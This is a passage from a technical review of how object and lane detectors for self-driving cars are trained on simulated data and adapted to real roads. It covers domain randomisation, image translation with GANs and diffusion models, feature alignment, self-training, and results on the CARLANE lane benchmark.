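Chen and Kuo stretched the simulated objects to the typical real size and kept more of the points on them. Further training on the corrected scenes raised the AP for cars from about 0.56 to 0.63 on real validation recordings. In Los Angeles, where the simulated trucks were 2.6 metres too short, the same correction raised the AP for trucks by 0.064. It didn't help with other vehicles there, whose sizes were closer to the real ones. This suggests that size and point density were causes of the loss, but Chen and Kuo changed both at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

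The digital twins also contained no walking pedestrians, so Chen and Kuo trained the detector on pedestrians they built from simple rounded shapes. But in validation recordings from Los Angeles, two thirds of its confident pedestrian detections were on unlabelled clutter such as bollards, bins, shrubs and parked bicycles. The twin had none of this clutter, so the detector had never had to distinguish it from people. Adding unlabelled clutter to the Hannover training data raised the AP for pedestrians by 0.062 in validation, but by only 0.009 in the final test.

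Labelling conventions also affected the scores. A third of the "Person" labels in one set of Hannover recordings were boxes the size of a bicycle, because the annotators had labelled cyclists as people. A detected box that fitted only the rider's body would overlap too little with the label to count as a match. Chen and Kuo added rules that adjusted the boxes after detection, including one that output bicycle-sized boxes for riders. The AP for people rose from 0.308 to 0.359 without retraining.

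In *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)*, Kumar and Soni (2026) found that the real LiDAR leaned by about 6.5 degrees, while the ground in their simulated scans was level. At 40 metres, that angle can shift the ground by more than 4 metres. Rotating each real scan until its ground was level raised the mean AP from 0.158 to 0.372 on development data.

Even after these corrections, Kumar and Soni's AP for pedestrians was only 0.45. Both teams also had an advantage over carmakers, because their sensors stood still and they could measure each junction in advance.

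### Realism or variety?

Researchers disagree about whether simulated data should look more like reality or vary more widely. Support for variety comes partly from domain randomisation, which varies textures, light and poses so much that real images look like one more variation. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which variety helped more than visual realism. PASTA also supports variety, since it improves a detector by adding random disturbance to the images. But it adds the kind of variation that real images have and simulated ones lack, so it also makes the images statistically more realistic.

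Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested the effect of variety by adding artificial fog to real clear-weather images. Detectors trained on mixed fog densities did about as well with 75% of the images as detectors trained on a single density with all of them. However, the streets and people in those images were real.

*RealDriveSim* (2025) attributes the large domain gap of CARLA datasets to their artificial-looking scenes, but it does so while arguing for its own, more realistic dataset. Synscapes, a photorealistic simulated dataset modelled on Cityscapes, provides better evidence. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on Synscapes did better on real images than models trained on Grand Theft Auto V or SYNTHIA. However, Synscapes imitates the content of Cityscapes as well as its look, and either could explain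 the result.

Simulated images can match or beat real ones from elsewhere if their content accurately represents the place where the detector will be used. When Lim and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on simulated scenes of the test districts, its mean AP was 0.055 higher than when they trained it on real data from other places. A second detector did about equally well with either. Training on real data from the test districts still gave a higher mean AP than training on the simulated scenes, by 0.033 for the first detector and 0.062 for the second.

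Generative networks that make simulated video look real can get a pedestrian's pose wrong, keeping the person's outline but turning them to face the other way. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) reduced these reversals among nearby pedestrians by 27% by giving such a network the exact position of each body part. The paper also reports that more faithful poses go with better pedestrian detection, but this correlation does not show that the poses caused the improvement.

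Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of realism. In Mohamed and Huang's study, people compared how the fog looked and preferred the new fog to an older method's in 93% of comparisons. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for the difference in style between datasets. By this score, Virtual KITTI 2 is closer to real images than the original Virtual KITTI. Neither measure shows by itself that a detector will work better.

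Chen and Kuo showed that a realism score can be misleading. The challenge also graded teams on how closely a set of simulated scans resembled real ones. Chen and Kuo raised their score from 0.589 to 0.947, almost matching the 0.949 that two sets of real scans scored against each other. They did this by putting the right number of points in each small region of space, but they placed about 71% of the points at random within their regions, so most of the points did not come from any simulated object.

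Simulated data can also vary in ways that don't help a detector. Bhowmick and colleagues put many different computer-generated faces on one 3D pedestrian and added the resulting scenes to real training data. This raised the camera detector's AP50 on KITTI from 0.880 to 0.917 but lowered the LiDAR detector's from 0.480 to 0.452. New face textures give a LiDAR detector no new shapes to learn from, and the simulated scans added geometric errors. The team did not test the same pedestrian with a single face, so the varied faces may have contributed little to the camera detector's gain.

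These results suggest that simulated images should be accurate in things engineers can measure, such as the angle of a sensor or the size of a truck, and varied in things that change constantly, such as light and clothing. This reading is tentative because none of the experiments varied realism and variety separately for pedestrians, and none tested a lane detector. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that some real-world variation cannot be predicted, so the gap may never close completely.

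## How do the adaptation methods work, and how does each fail?

Domain randomisation and image translation change the simulated images, while feature alignment changes the features that the network computes from them. Self-training adds real images, labelled by a detector, to the training data. Engineers often combine these methods, but each depends on its own assumption about how simulated and real roads are related.

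These assumptions can fail when, for example, a person crouches at the kerb at dusk, 40 metres ahead of the car, but the simulated training set contains only pedestrians standing or walking in daylight. The crouching person is about 0.9 metres high and 0.6 metres wide. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel image with a 90-degree view, they fill a box about 14 pixels high and 10 wide, or about 140 of the image's 921,600 pixels.

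### Domain randomisation

The engineer lists the simulator's settings, chooses a range for each, and has the simulator draw new values at random for every image. Hofmeijer and colleagues name lighting, texture, background and pose as typical settings. Many teams also vary the camera's height, angle and lens. Training then looks for the network parameters that minimise the average error over all these draws:

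average over random settings s of: loss(detector's output on image(s), label(s))

In domain randomisation, a cue that changes from image to image, such as coat colour, does little to reduce the average training error, so training favours cues that persist, such as the arrangement of head, trunk and legs. The method needs no real images, but it assumes that conditions on real roads fall within the ranges chosen for the simulation.

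Engineers can also add variation without rendering new scenes. Each layer of a detection network produces many channels, which are grids of responses to particular patterns. The mean and spread of a channel depend largely on the image's style, such as its light and texture, and less on where objects are. Some methods swap these statistics between training images. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe the criticism that swapping adds little variety when all the images come from one source. This criticism applies directly to simulation. Multiplying the statistics by random factors centred on 1 worked better for detectors, because it can produce styles that no training image has.

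None of this makes a standing figure crouch, because the simulator has only the poses someone has added. Choosing every joint angle at random doesn't solve the problem, because most combinations are positions no human body can adopt.

Even after someone adds the pose to the simulator, its combination with a particular lighting and distance may be rare. Suppose 2% of simulated pedestrians crouch, 5% appear at dusk and 10% are about 40 metres away, and the simulator draws these settings independently. Only one pedestrian in 10,000 has all three, so a set with 24,000 pedestrians would contain two or three. An engineer who foresees the case can generate more examples, but no range of settings is sure to cover variation that nobody predicted.

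Widening the ranges too far also removes useful cues. If lane paint can be any colour in simulation, the detector cannot learn to use colour to identify it, even though real paint is nearly always white or yellow.

### Image translation with adversarial networks

Image translation is meant to make each simulated image look real while keeping its layout, so that the simulator's labels still apply. This would be simple if every simulated image had a matching photograph. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car on a track small enough to produce such pairs. The team aligned 2,559 simulated images with real ones and trained a network to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between them. In the simulator, a driving network trained on real images strayed an average of 13.1 cm from its route with translated images, compared with 28.0 cm without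 translation. On a public road, matching a simulated image to a photograph would require every car and pedestrian to be in the same place in both.

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed the need for pairs. Their method, CycleGAN, needs only a collection of images from each domain. A generator G turns simulated images into realistic ones, and a discriminator D gives every image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real. Both networks train on the same adversarial loss:

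average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(G(simulated image)))

Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it. If D scores real images at 0.9 and translated ones at 0.1, the value is about −0.21. If D can no longer tell the two apart and scores every image at 0.5, the value falls to −1.39.

This loss compares whole collections of images, so it does not tie a translated image to its original. A generator that turned every simulated street into a convincing photograph of some other street would satisfy it, and all the labels would be wrong. CycleGAN therefore trains another generator, F, which translates real images into simulated ones. A cycle-consistency loss measures how much an image changes when it passes through both:

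average of |F(G(simulated)) − simulated| + average of |G(F(real)) − real|

Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. Their method changed colour and texture well but had little success changing shapes. For example, it could plausibly make a daytime street look like dusk, but it would not make a walking pedestrian crouch.

*CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) combined this kind of translation with feature alignment and a task loss. The task loss trains the final network on translated images with the simulator's original labels (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2018). This makes the translation serve recognition as well as appearance, but it assumes that the labels still fit the translated images.

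### How a pedestrian disappears while the label stays

After translation, the labels often no longer match the images. In *Synthetic Data for Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis written at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, Savkin (2023) examined 3D pedestrians that a program had inserted into real street images. Some vanished during translation because the discriminator had quickly learned to recognise objects unlike any in the real dataset, and the generator could reduce its loss by removing them.

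Suppose the engineer has now added crouching people to the simulator, but the real collection contains almost none. A crouching figure helps the discriminator identify the image as simulated, so the generator can lower the adversarial loss by painting kerb over the figure. The cycle-consistency loss barely discourages this. If the return translation gets all 140 of the person's pixels wrong by half the brightness range, the image's average error rises by 0.00008. Even when this error is multiplied by ten, the penalty is less than 0.001. The generator can also avoid the penalty by leaving a trace that is too faint for people to notice but that F can use to rebuild the figure.

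The simulator's label still marks a person at that spot, so the detector trains on an empty kerb labelled as a pedestrian. Enough of these examples teach it to raise false alarms at kerbs, and it still gets no useful examples of crouching people. Lane labels can also stop matching the image if the generator paints over a faded line or turns a crack into a new line.

Translation can also add content that was not in the simulated image, because the generator can lower its loss by adding whatever is more common in the real collection than in the simulated one. Savkin traced such errors to differences in how often each class appears in the two collections. If the generator adds pedestrians, they have no labels, so the detector learns to treat them as background.

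One of the remedies Savkin tested used separate discriminators for pedestrians and for everything else, so that an unusual pedestrian was compared only with other pedestrians. A mask hid the rest of the image, and the network reapplied it after every layer because its calculations mix neighbouring pixels. Pedestrians made up only 5% of the pixels, so Savkin also reduced the weight of the background to stop it from dominating. The inserted pedestrians then survived translation. But this method also requires the locations of pedestrians in the real images, which Savkin took from human labels.

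Another remedy separates each image into a content code and a style code and changes only the style. This needs no real labels and preserves the layout better, but Savkin found that it limited how much the generator could change. Penalizing any difference between the original and the translation is simpler and had worked for close-ups of eyes and hands, but Savkin considered it unsuitable for complex street scenes.

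### Diffusion models and their controls

Newer translators mostly use diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to real images or videos, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. This process alone would produce a plausible street unrelated to the simulated one, so engineers add controls.

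*Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how such controls work. The team froze a large video model and attached a small control branch for each kind of guidance. The guidance can be a depth map, which gives the distance to each surface; an edge map, which traces outlines; a segmentation map, which marks the area of each object; or a blurred copy of the video. Each branch's output passes through a layer whose weights start at zero and is then added to the main model's calculations. The branch therefore changes nothing at the start of training, and its influence grows only as far as it helps the model predict the noise.

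Training each branch took 1,024 processors between two and four weeks. The user can then combine branches and give each a different weight in different parts of the image. For example, edges and the blurred copy can hold a pedestrian in place while a segmentation map lets the background vary. Tighter control also limits adaptation. In *Cosmos-Transfer1*, foreground objects under edge and blur control hardly changed between versions of a scene, so a simulated pedestrian under the same control may keep much of its simulated look.

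*Synthetic camera data generation for autonomous driving detection models* (Tsutake, 2026) describes how the Japanese self-driving company TIER IV uses this approach. A simulator supplies video, object masks and edge maps, the language model Cosmos Reason writes a description of the scene, and Cosmos Transfer generates the realistic video. TIER IV found the results usable for training detectors, but the summary of Tsutake's talk gives no accuracy figures.

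A control input, such as a depth map, preserves only the scene details it contains. Lane paint has almost no height, so it hardly shows in a depth map. When the NVIDIA team used depth alone, a solid line down the middle of the road disappeared, and adding a segmentation map restored it. Using only a LiDAR scan produced wrong lane markings. Combining LiDAR with a detailed road map helped, but the lanes that a separate network detected in the generated video still had only about 52% overlap with the true lanes. Some of that error may come from the detection network. The rest would mean that lane labels from the original scene are wrong for the generated one.

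The model can also lose the crouching pedestrian for other reasons. Edge maps depend on contrast, and a dark coat against a hedge at dusk has little. Depth maps can be nearly uniform far from the camera. Before processing the video, the model compresses it into units that each cover 16 by 16 pixels over about eight frames, and the crouching person is smaller than one unit. If the controls carry no clear sign of a person, the model fills the space with whatever usually appears beside a kerb.

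Azer and Flohr measured how well pedestrians from CARLA survived translation by a later version of Cosmos Transfer under depth control. They ran a pose estimator, a network that locates body joints, on the translated video and counted how many of the simulated pedestrians it could recover:

| Distance | Depth control | Depth and body control |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 m | 91% | 94% |
| 15–30 m | 64% | 68% |
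| Over 30 m | 23% | 17% |

The estimator struggled with distant pedestrians even before translation, so we can't tell from the low figures beyond 30 metres how many people vanished. Errors are easier to interpret for nearby pedestrians. With depth control alone, those whose direction could be judged faced the wrong way in 53% of frames, about the rate expected by chance, because depth hardly distinguishes a person's front from their back.

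Azer and Flohr's body control colours each pixel of a pedestrian by its place on a standard human body. Training also weighted errors on pedestrians five times as heavily as errors elsewhere. The share of pedestrians facing the wrong way fell to 16%. A pedestrian who faces the wrong way still fits the same bounding box, so this mistake harms a detector less than it harms software that predicts where the person will walk. Adding the translated frames to real training images did not improve a pedestrian detector.

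In the same experiments, training the body control on real video instead of simulated video made the pedestrians look more real, but reduced the share of nearby joints in roughly the right place from 81% to 69%. The poses in the real video were estimates, while the simulator supplied exact ones. The standard body also represents children, carried objects and mobility aids poorly, so the control is least reliable for some of the people simulators already tend to leave out.

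Translation can also run in the opposite direction, inside the car. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe methods that leave the trained network unchanged and use a diffusion model to make each incoming real image look more like the training data. A diffusion model trained only on simulated streets has no example of the crouching pedestrian and might remove them from the live image, which could be worse than leaving the image alone. Speed is another obstacle, since the NVIDIA model needed 141 seconds on one processor to generate five seconds of video.

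### Borrowing the look of one photograph

*ASTAD* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator that needs no additional training. It takes a labelled simulated image and one unlabelled photograph and tries to transfer texture only between areas of the same class, such as from real road to simulated road. Earlier methods of this kind also needed labels for the photograph, and without those labels they could spread leaves from a tree-lined street over roads and cars.

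ASTAD compensates for the missing labels with DINO, a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images. DINO converts each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, and patches that show similar things get similar lists. ASTAD averages the lists for each class in the simulated image, where the labels are known. It then assigns each patch of the photograph to the class with the most similar average.

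This gives a rough map of the photograph, which the method refines while the diffusion model runs. It repeats the comparison in several of the model's layers and changes the map only where all those layers agree. The refined map was right for 79% of pixels, up from 69%. But its mean IoU, which weights every class equally, was only 0.34. The difference suggests the map is fairly good for large surfaces such as road and much worse for small or rare classes.

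The model then borrows texture from places of the same class that match strongly, and keeps the simulated content where it finds no good match. It also shifts the average and spread of the features in each class towards those in the photograph. The share of the original features that it keeps in this step is

β = sigmoid(8 × (Nₛ − Nᵣ) / (Nₛ + Nᵣ))

where Nₛ and Nᵣ are the numbers of pixels of that class in the simulated image and the real photograph. The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the simulated image has 2,000 pedestrian pixels and the photograph has 500, β is 0.99 and this step leaves the pedestrians almost unchanged. That protects them from unreliable statistics, but it can leave simulated-looking people in a realistic street. A detector could then learn to find pedestrians by their artificial look, a shortcut that would fail on the road.

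If the crouching person, at 140 pixels, is the only pedestrian in the simulated image, and the photograph has 2,000 pixels of people walking, β is close to zero. The crouching person then takes on the average colour and contrast of the walkers, who may be in much better light. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that one photograph covers few situations. In one example, their method restyled the back of a car more strongly than the front because the photograph mostly showed cars from behind.

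Yao and colleagues tested the method on a network that labels every pixel of real street images. Training the network on translated images from Grand Theft Auto V raised its mean IoU from 0.275 to 0.309. Their main results combine all classes, so they do not show whether the network became better at recognising pedestrians.

### Feature alignment

Feature alignment leaves the images alone and tries to make the network's internal features the same for simulated and real ones. The classic method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. It has feature layers that process the image, a task network that uses the features to make predictions, and a domain classifier that uses them to guess whether the image was simulated or real. For a detector, the objective is

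detection loss − λ × domain loss

where λ sets the importance of alignment. The detection loss comes only from simulated images, since the real ones have no labels. The domain loss comes from both. Training adjusts the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss, and adjusts the feature layers to reduce the detection loss while increasing the domain loss.

A gradient reversal layer lets a single training procedure do both. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a loss changes when a parameter changes. The layer sits between the features and the domain classifier and passes the features through unchanged. When the gradient comes back, the layer multiplies it by −λ. Each parameter in the feature layers then changes by

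−step size × (detection gradient − λ × domain gradient)

Suppose the detection gradient is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the domain gradient is 0.2, the bracket equals 0.3 and the parameter still moves in the direction that helps detection. If the domain gradient is 0.8, the bracket equals −0.3 and the parameter moves the other way, which makes the domains look more alike but loses some detection accuracy.

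If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the estimated divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is zero. That estimate does not measure the joint error, which may even have grown, because alignment matches the overall distributions of features regardless of which object each feature comes from. The features of a crouching person could match those of simulated litter bins. The domain classifier would still do no better than chance, and the detector would classify the person as background with high confidence.

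DANN was developed to classify whole images, and alignment is harder for detection. In image-level alignment, the domain classifier processes every cell of a feature map. If each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, the example image has 3,600 cells, and the crouching person overlaps at most four. Most of the others contain road, sky and buildings. Training can therefore make the domains look alike mainly by aligning the background. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that researchers who applied this method to detectors saw little improvement and attributed this to the background.

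Object-level alignment applies the domain classifier only to regions the detector proposes as possible objects. This gives pedestrians more weight, but it misses any the detector doesn't propose, and a detector trained on upright figures may never propose a region containing a crouching pedestrian. Many methods combine image-level and object-level alignment and penalise disagreement between them. Others also try to align the relationship between features and outputs, so that similar features lead to similar classes and boxes in both domains. These methods must either estimate that relationship for real images without labels or use the labels that unsupervised adaptation is supposed to avoid.

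Alignment can also discard useful information. If the real images include dusk scenes and the simulated ones do not, the domain classifier can identify those images as real from their darkness alone. The feature layers can increase the domain loss by suppressing whatever distinguishes dark scenes from bright ones, but the detector may need that information to tell a pedestrian's coat from a hedge.

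Differences in how often pedestrians appear cause a more basic problem. Suppose pedestrians occupy 10% of the regions a detector examines in simulation, because the engineers wanted plenty of examples, but only 2% on real roads. If alignment is perfect, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so the detector must report pedestrians equally often in both. A detector that makes no mistakes in simulation will therefore report pedestrians in 10% of real regions, and at least 8% of all real regions will be false alarms. Better alignment cannot fix these errors because they result from the alignment itself. Researchers call it negative transfer when adaptation makes a detector perform worse than the simulation-only baseline.

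Engineers can reduce the problem by weighting simulated examples differently or by choosing images so that the simulated and real class frequencies match. Savkin used such matching for image translation and found that it reduced invented content. However, the method requires the class frequencies of the real images, which an engineer without labels can only estimate.

### Self-training

Self-training uses a detector's own output on real images as labels. In the common mean-teacher version, two copies of the same network play different roles. The student trains in the ordinary way, while the teacher produces the labels. After each training step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

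new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

A typical value of α is 0.999. Each student's contribution to the teacher's moving average then takes about 700 steps to fade by half, so one bad batch of images has little effect on the teacher.

For each real image, the teacher receives a lightly altered version, perhaps just flipped, and outputs boxes with confidence scores. Boxes that score above a threshold become pseudo-labels. The student receives a heavily altered version of the image, with changed colours, blur or missing patches, and learns to produce the same boxes. It also keeps training on simulated images with exact labels. The method assumes that the teacher's confident detections are mostly right and that learning from them will help the student with harder cases.

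*MixUDA* (Gil-Pérez, Cores and Mucientes, 2025) adds two ways of mixing images to make the transition from simulated to real more gradual. They are based on mosaic, which arranges several images in a grid, and mixup, which lays one image over another. With these, the detector performed nearly as well as one trained directly on the real domain.

The threshold determines which errors enter the pseudo-labels. For the invented detector in the table of confidence thresholds, a threshold of 0.7 would leave 20 of the 50 pedestrians unlabeled, and a threshold of 0.2 would make half of the labels false. Confidence scores also become less reliable on unfamiliar images.

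A missing label does more harm than a missing example. In ordinary detector training, every part of an image without a box counts as background. Suppose the teacher gives a crouching pedestrian a score of 0.15. That is below the threshold, so the box is dropped and the student trains on that part of the image as background. The student's score for crouching people may fall to 0.10. The teacher's weights are then updated towards the student's, so its score falls too. Each round can reinforce the original mistake, even if the real images include thousands of crouching people.

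Some systems exclude uncertain regions from training, so a region with a person score of 0.15 is labelled neither person nor background. This keeps training from reinforcing the mistake but does not correct it. Self-training can teach the student to detect the crouching pedestrian only if something connects that pose to one the teacher already recognises. If the real images include people who are slightly bent, the teacher may detect some of them, the student may learn from those, and later rounds may extend to deeper crouches. In video, a program could also track a standing person as they bend down and carry the label into the later frames. A person whom the teacher misses in every frame and every intermediate pose gets no label.

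False detections can reinforce themselves in the same way. If the teacher regularly labels a type of bollard as a person with high confidence, the student learns that error from real images as if it were correct information about the target domain. Similarly, a lane detector can learn to treat tar seams as lane lines if the teacher confidently labels them that way.

### What pretrained networks add

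Recent work increasingly starts from a large pretrained backbone, such as DINO or CLIP. The backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features. DINO learned from images alone, while CLIP learned by matching images with their captions. Both were trained on far more real photographs than any driving dataset contains, probably including many of people crouching, so the adaptation method has less of the gap between simulated and real images left to close.

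Such a backbone can help self-training, because a teacher that already responds to people in unusual poses misses fewer of them at the start. It can also help translation, as in ASTAD, where DINO matches real and simulated classes without labels. The NVIDIA team found that Cosmos Transfer could generate scenes and effects missing from its driving data because it retained what it had learned from earlier training on internet video.

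CLIP lets engineers describe in words a condition that their training images lack. It places images and text in the same numerical space, so the difference between the descriptions "a street by day" and "a street at dusk" gives a direction in that space. Moving a daytime image's features in that direction imitates dusk without any image of dusk. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe detectors that use this method for weather and time of day. The method suits conditions that affect the whole image. A crouching pedestrian is harder to imitate, because crouching changes the person's shape and the correct bounding box, and a general shift in the features does not supply a new box.

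The benefits also depend on the detector. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that the ViTDet detector performed strongly on unfamiliar data after pretraining on a massive dataset, but much worse after training on smaller ones. Even large pretrained models lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Freezing a backbone stops simulated images from overwriting its features, but they can still alter the later layers, which differed most in Ljungqvist and colleagues' experiment.

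Pretraining also affects comparisons between methods. A simulation-only baseline with a DINO backbone has already learned from millions of real photographs, even if all its driving images came from a simulator. If researchers compare an adapted detector that uses DINO with an older baseline that does not, they may credit the adaptation method with an improvement that came from the backbone.

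## How much does adaptation help lane detection?

On CARLANE, the benchmark by Gebele and colleagues, adaptation recovers between a third and three quarters of the accuracy that a lane detector loses on real images. The review *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists CARLANE as the only dataset with both simulated and real images for testing adaptation. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the same few real roads.

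CARLANE consists of three datasets. TuLane has 24,000 labelled simulated images, 3,268 unlabelled TuSimple images, and another 2,782 real images for testing. MoLane has 80,000 simulated images and 43,843 from a one-eighth-scale model car driven around indoor tracks with clean white lines. MuLane mixes the two, so a single detector has to adapt to both highways and model tracks.

The detector is UFLD, short for Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection. It divides each of 56 image rows into 100 cells. For each lane line, it selects the cell that the line crosses in each row, or no cell if the line is absent from that row. A cell is about 13 pixels wide, so a prediction in the neighbouring cell still falls within TuSimple's 20-pixel tolerance.

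Gebele and colleagues trained UFLD on the simulated images and tried four ways of adapting it. DANN aligns features through a gradient reversal layer. ADDA trains a separate feature network for real images and freezes the part that outputs the lanes. SGADA adds pseudo-labels to ADDA. Their own method, SGPCS, groups images with similar features, matches the groups across simulated and real images, and also uses pseudo-labels.

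### Results on US highways

The team ran the TuLane experiment with two backbones, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and the 34-layer ResNet-34. All figures are percentages:

| | ResNet-34: accuracy | Missed lines | False lines | ResNet-18: accuracy | Missed lines | False lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only | 89.42 | 21.19 | 32.35 | 87.43 | 23.48 | 34.21 |
| DANN | 91.06 | 18.54 | 30.17 | 88.74 | 21.64 | 32.71 |
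| ADDA | 91.39 | 16.63 | 28.76 | 90.72 | 17.67 | 29.73 |
| SGADA | 92.04 | 15.99 | 28.18 | 91.70 | 16.10 | 28.42 |
| SGPCS | 93.29 | 12.73 | 25.68 | 91.55 | 16.16 | 28.52 |
| Real-trained | 94.43 | 7.20 | 20.74 | 94.97 | 3.84 | 18.05 |

With ResNet-34, SGPCS closed 3.87 points of the 5.01-point accuracy gap between the two baselines (77%), but only 8.46 points of the 13.99-point gap in missed lines (60%). The adapted detector still missed nearly twice as many lines as the one trained on real data.

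The adapted detector looks better on accuracy because accuracy gives partial credit for lines the detector missed. If it had placed no correct points on the 12.73% of lines it missed, its accuracy could not have exceeded 87.27%. It reached 93.29%, so about half of the points on those lines must have been correct. If adaptation raises the number of correct points on a 40-point line from 20 to 32, accuracy on that line rises from 50% to 80%, but the line still counts as missed because it needs 85%. Two more correct points would meet that threshold while adding only 5 percentage points to the line's accuracy.

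SGADA was the most accurate method with ResNet-18. It closed 57% of the accuracy gap and 38% of the gap in missed lines, but still missed four times as many lines as the detector trained on real data.

ResNet-34 looks better partly because its real-trained baseline was worse, missing 7.20% of lines compared with 3.84% for the smaller network's baseline. Measured against the better of the two real-trained detectors, the adapted ResNet-34 closed 70% of the accuracy gap and 49% of the gap in missed lines, so the share of the gap closed means little without the baselines.

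### The model car and the mixed dataset

The same calculation for all three datasets, using the most accurate method in each case, gives a less regular picture:

| Dataset and backbone | Accuracy gap closed | Missed-line gap closed | Lines missed after adaptation | Lines missed by real-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuLane, ResNet-34 | 77% | 60% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| TuLane, ResNet-18 | 57% | 38% | 16.1% | 3.8% |
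| MoLane, ResNet-34 | 50% | 67% | 8.8% | 0.03% |
| MoLane, ResNet-18 | 57% | 75% | 7.3% | 0.05% |
| MuLane, ResNet-34 | 32% | 32% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| MuLane, ResNet-18 | 41% | 33% | 26.1% | 11.5% |

On the model car, adaptation closed more of the gap in missed lines than of the gap in accuracy, so accuracy does not always overstate the benefit of adaptation. But the share of the gap closed is misleading here. With ResNet-34, adaptation closed 67% of the gap in missed lines, yet the detector still missed one line in 11, while the detector trained on real data missed about one in 3,300. MuLane was the hardest of the three datasets. Even after adaptation, the detector missed a quarter of the lines, and about 40% of the lines it drew were wrong.

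DANN sometimes made lane detection worse. With ResNet-18 on MoLane, it lowered accuracy from 88.15% to 85.25% and raised missed lines from 28.45% to 36.18%. On MuLane, missed lines rose from 33.36% to 41.69%. Gebele and colleagues suggest that the simulated images contained lane positions that the real images lacked, a mismatch that was larger in MoLane and MuLane than in TuLane. With ResNet-34, DANN helped on MoLane and made almost no difference on MuLane. Without real labels, an engineer would have had no direct way to tell whether DANN had helped.

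The better methods also aligned the domains only partly. When Gebele and colleagues plotted the networks' features, they still saw large clusters that came from a single domain.

### Earlier results

*Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection* (Garnett and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to apply unsupervised adaptation to lanes, according to *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection and Classification in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hudson and colleagues, 2022). Garnett and colleagues made 50,000 labelled images in the modelling program Blender, with random lane layouts, road textures and objects. They translated the images with CycleGAN and then trained a detector to locate lanes in three dimensions. Hu and colleagues think the Blender scenes had good variety in road shape but too little in the appearance of the lanes and their surroundings.

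Hu and colleagues therefore built Simulanes, a program that collects lane images from CARLA in towns, in the countryside and on highways, in varying weather. To label the lane lines, it takes the centre of each lane from CARLA's road map and shifts it half a lane width to each side. They left out two of CARLA's towns because the labels did not match the painted lines.

They also used UFLD and tested it on TuSimple:

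| Training | Lane accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulation-only | 82.60% |
| Translated images, first translation method (UNIT) | 77.55% |
| Translated images, second translation method (MUNIT) | 78.61% |
| Feature alignment | 82.90% |
| Real-trained | 95.38% |

Feature alignment closed 0.3 points of a nearly 13-point gap, a gain well within the variation between training runs. Translating the images first made the detector worse. The translated images had very little contrast between the road and its markings, probably because nothing in the translator's training rewarded it for keeping thin lines visible.

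Alignment appeared to help more with telling dashed lines from continuous ones, where accuracy rose from 42% to 55%. But the detector trained on real data scored only 37%, lower than the one without adaptation. The test set for line types was small, and the team had picked its models for finding lines rather than classifying them, so the gain is hard to interpret.

The simulated data itself may have mattered more than the adaptation. Among detectors of the same type trained only on simulated images, those in Gebele and colleagues' CARLANE scored 5 to 7 points higher on TuSimple than Hu and colleagues' did. Gebele and colleagues had seven times as many simulated images and had matched their mix of curves to TuSimple's. The comparison is rough because they had also corrected some of the test labels. Hu and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the simulated data matters, since accuracy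 generally rose as they increased the number of simulated images from 3,268 to 16,344.

### Later results on CARLANE

General adaptation methods suit large objects better than lane lines, which cover few pixels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Lane Detection via Contextual Contrast and Aggregation* (Zhou, Feng and Li, 2024) presents DACCA, a method designed for lane lines. It combines self-training with stored averages of each line's features, one for simulated images and one for real ones. Training moves each pixel's features towards the averages for its own line and away from those for other lines.

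Accuracy after adaptation depended heavily on the detector. On TuLane, DACCA raised the accuracy of an older detector, SCNN, from 77.4% to 84.0%, still below the 87.2% that the newer RTFormer reached without adaptation. Adapting RTFormer raised its accuracy to 92.2%. The adapted RTFormer missed 12.6% of lines, about the same as CARLANE's best detector from 2022, but only 15.1% of the lines it drew were wrong, compared with 25.7% for the CARLANE detector. Zhou and colleagues don't report TuLane results for an RTFormer trained on real data, so we can't tell how far the adapted version still falls short of one.

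DACCA is also sensitive to its settings, such as the confidence a pixel needs before training uses it as an example of its lane line. With SCNN, a value of 0.2 gave 84.0% accuracy, while 0.1 gave 81.3% and 0.3 gave 80.8%. Changing the value by 0.1 in either direction therefore lost between two fifths and half of the accuracy DACCA had gained. Finding the right value requires labelled real images.

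In *Real-Time Fully Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bhardwaj, Wan and colleagues (2023) adapted the detector while it was running. After each image, their method updates only the network's normalisation layers, which hold about 1% of its parameters. These layers standardise the features using their average and spread. The update recalculates the average and spread from the new image and adjusts the scaling to make the detector's output more confident. On a small computer suitable for a car, detecting the lanes and updating the network together kept up with a camera taking 30 images a second.

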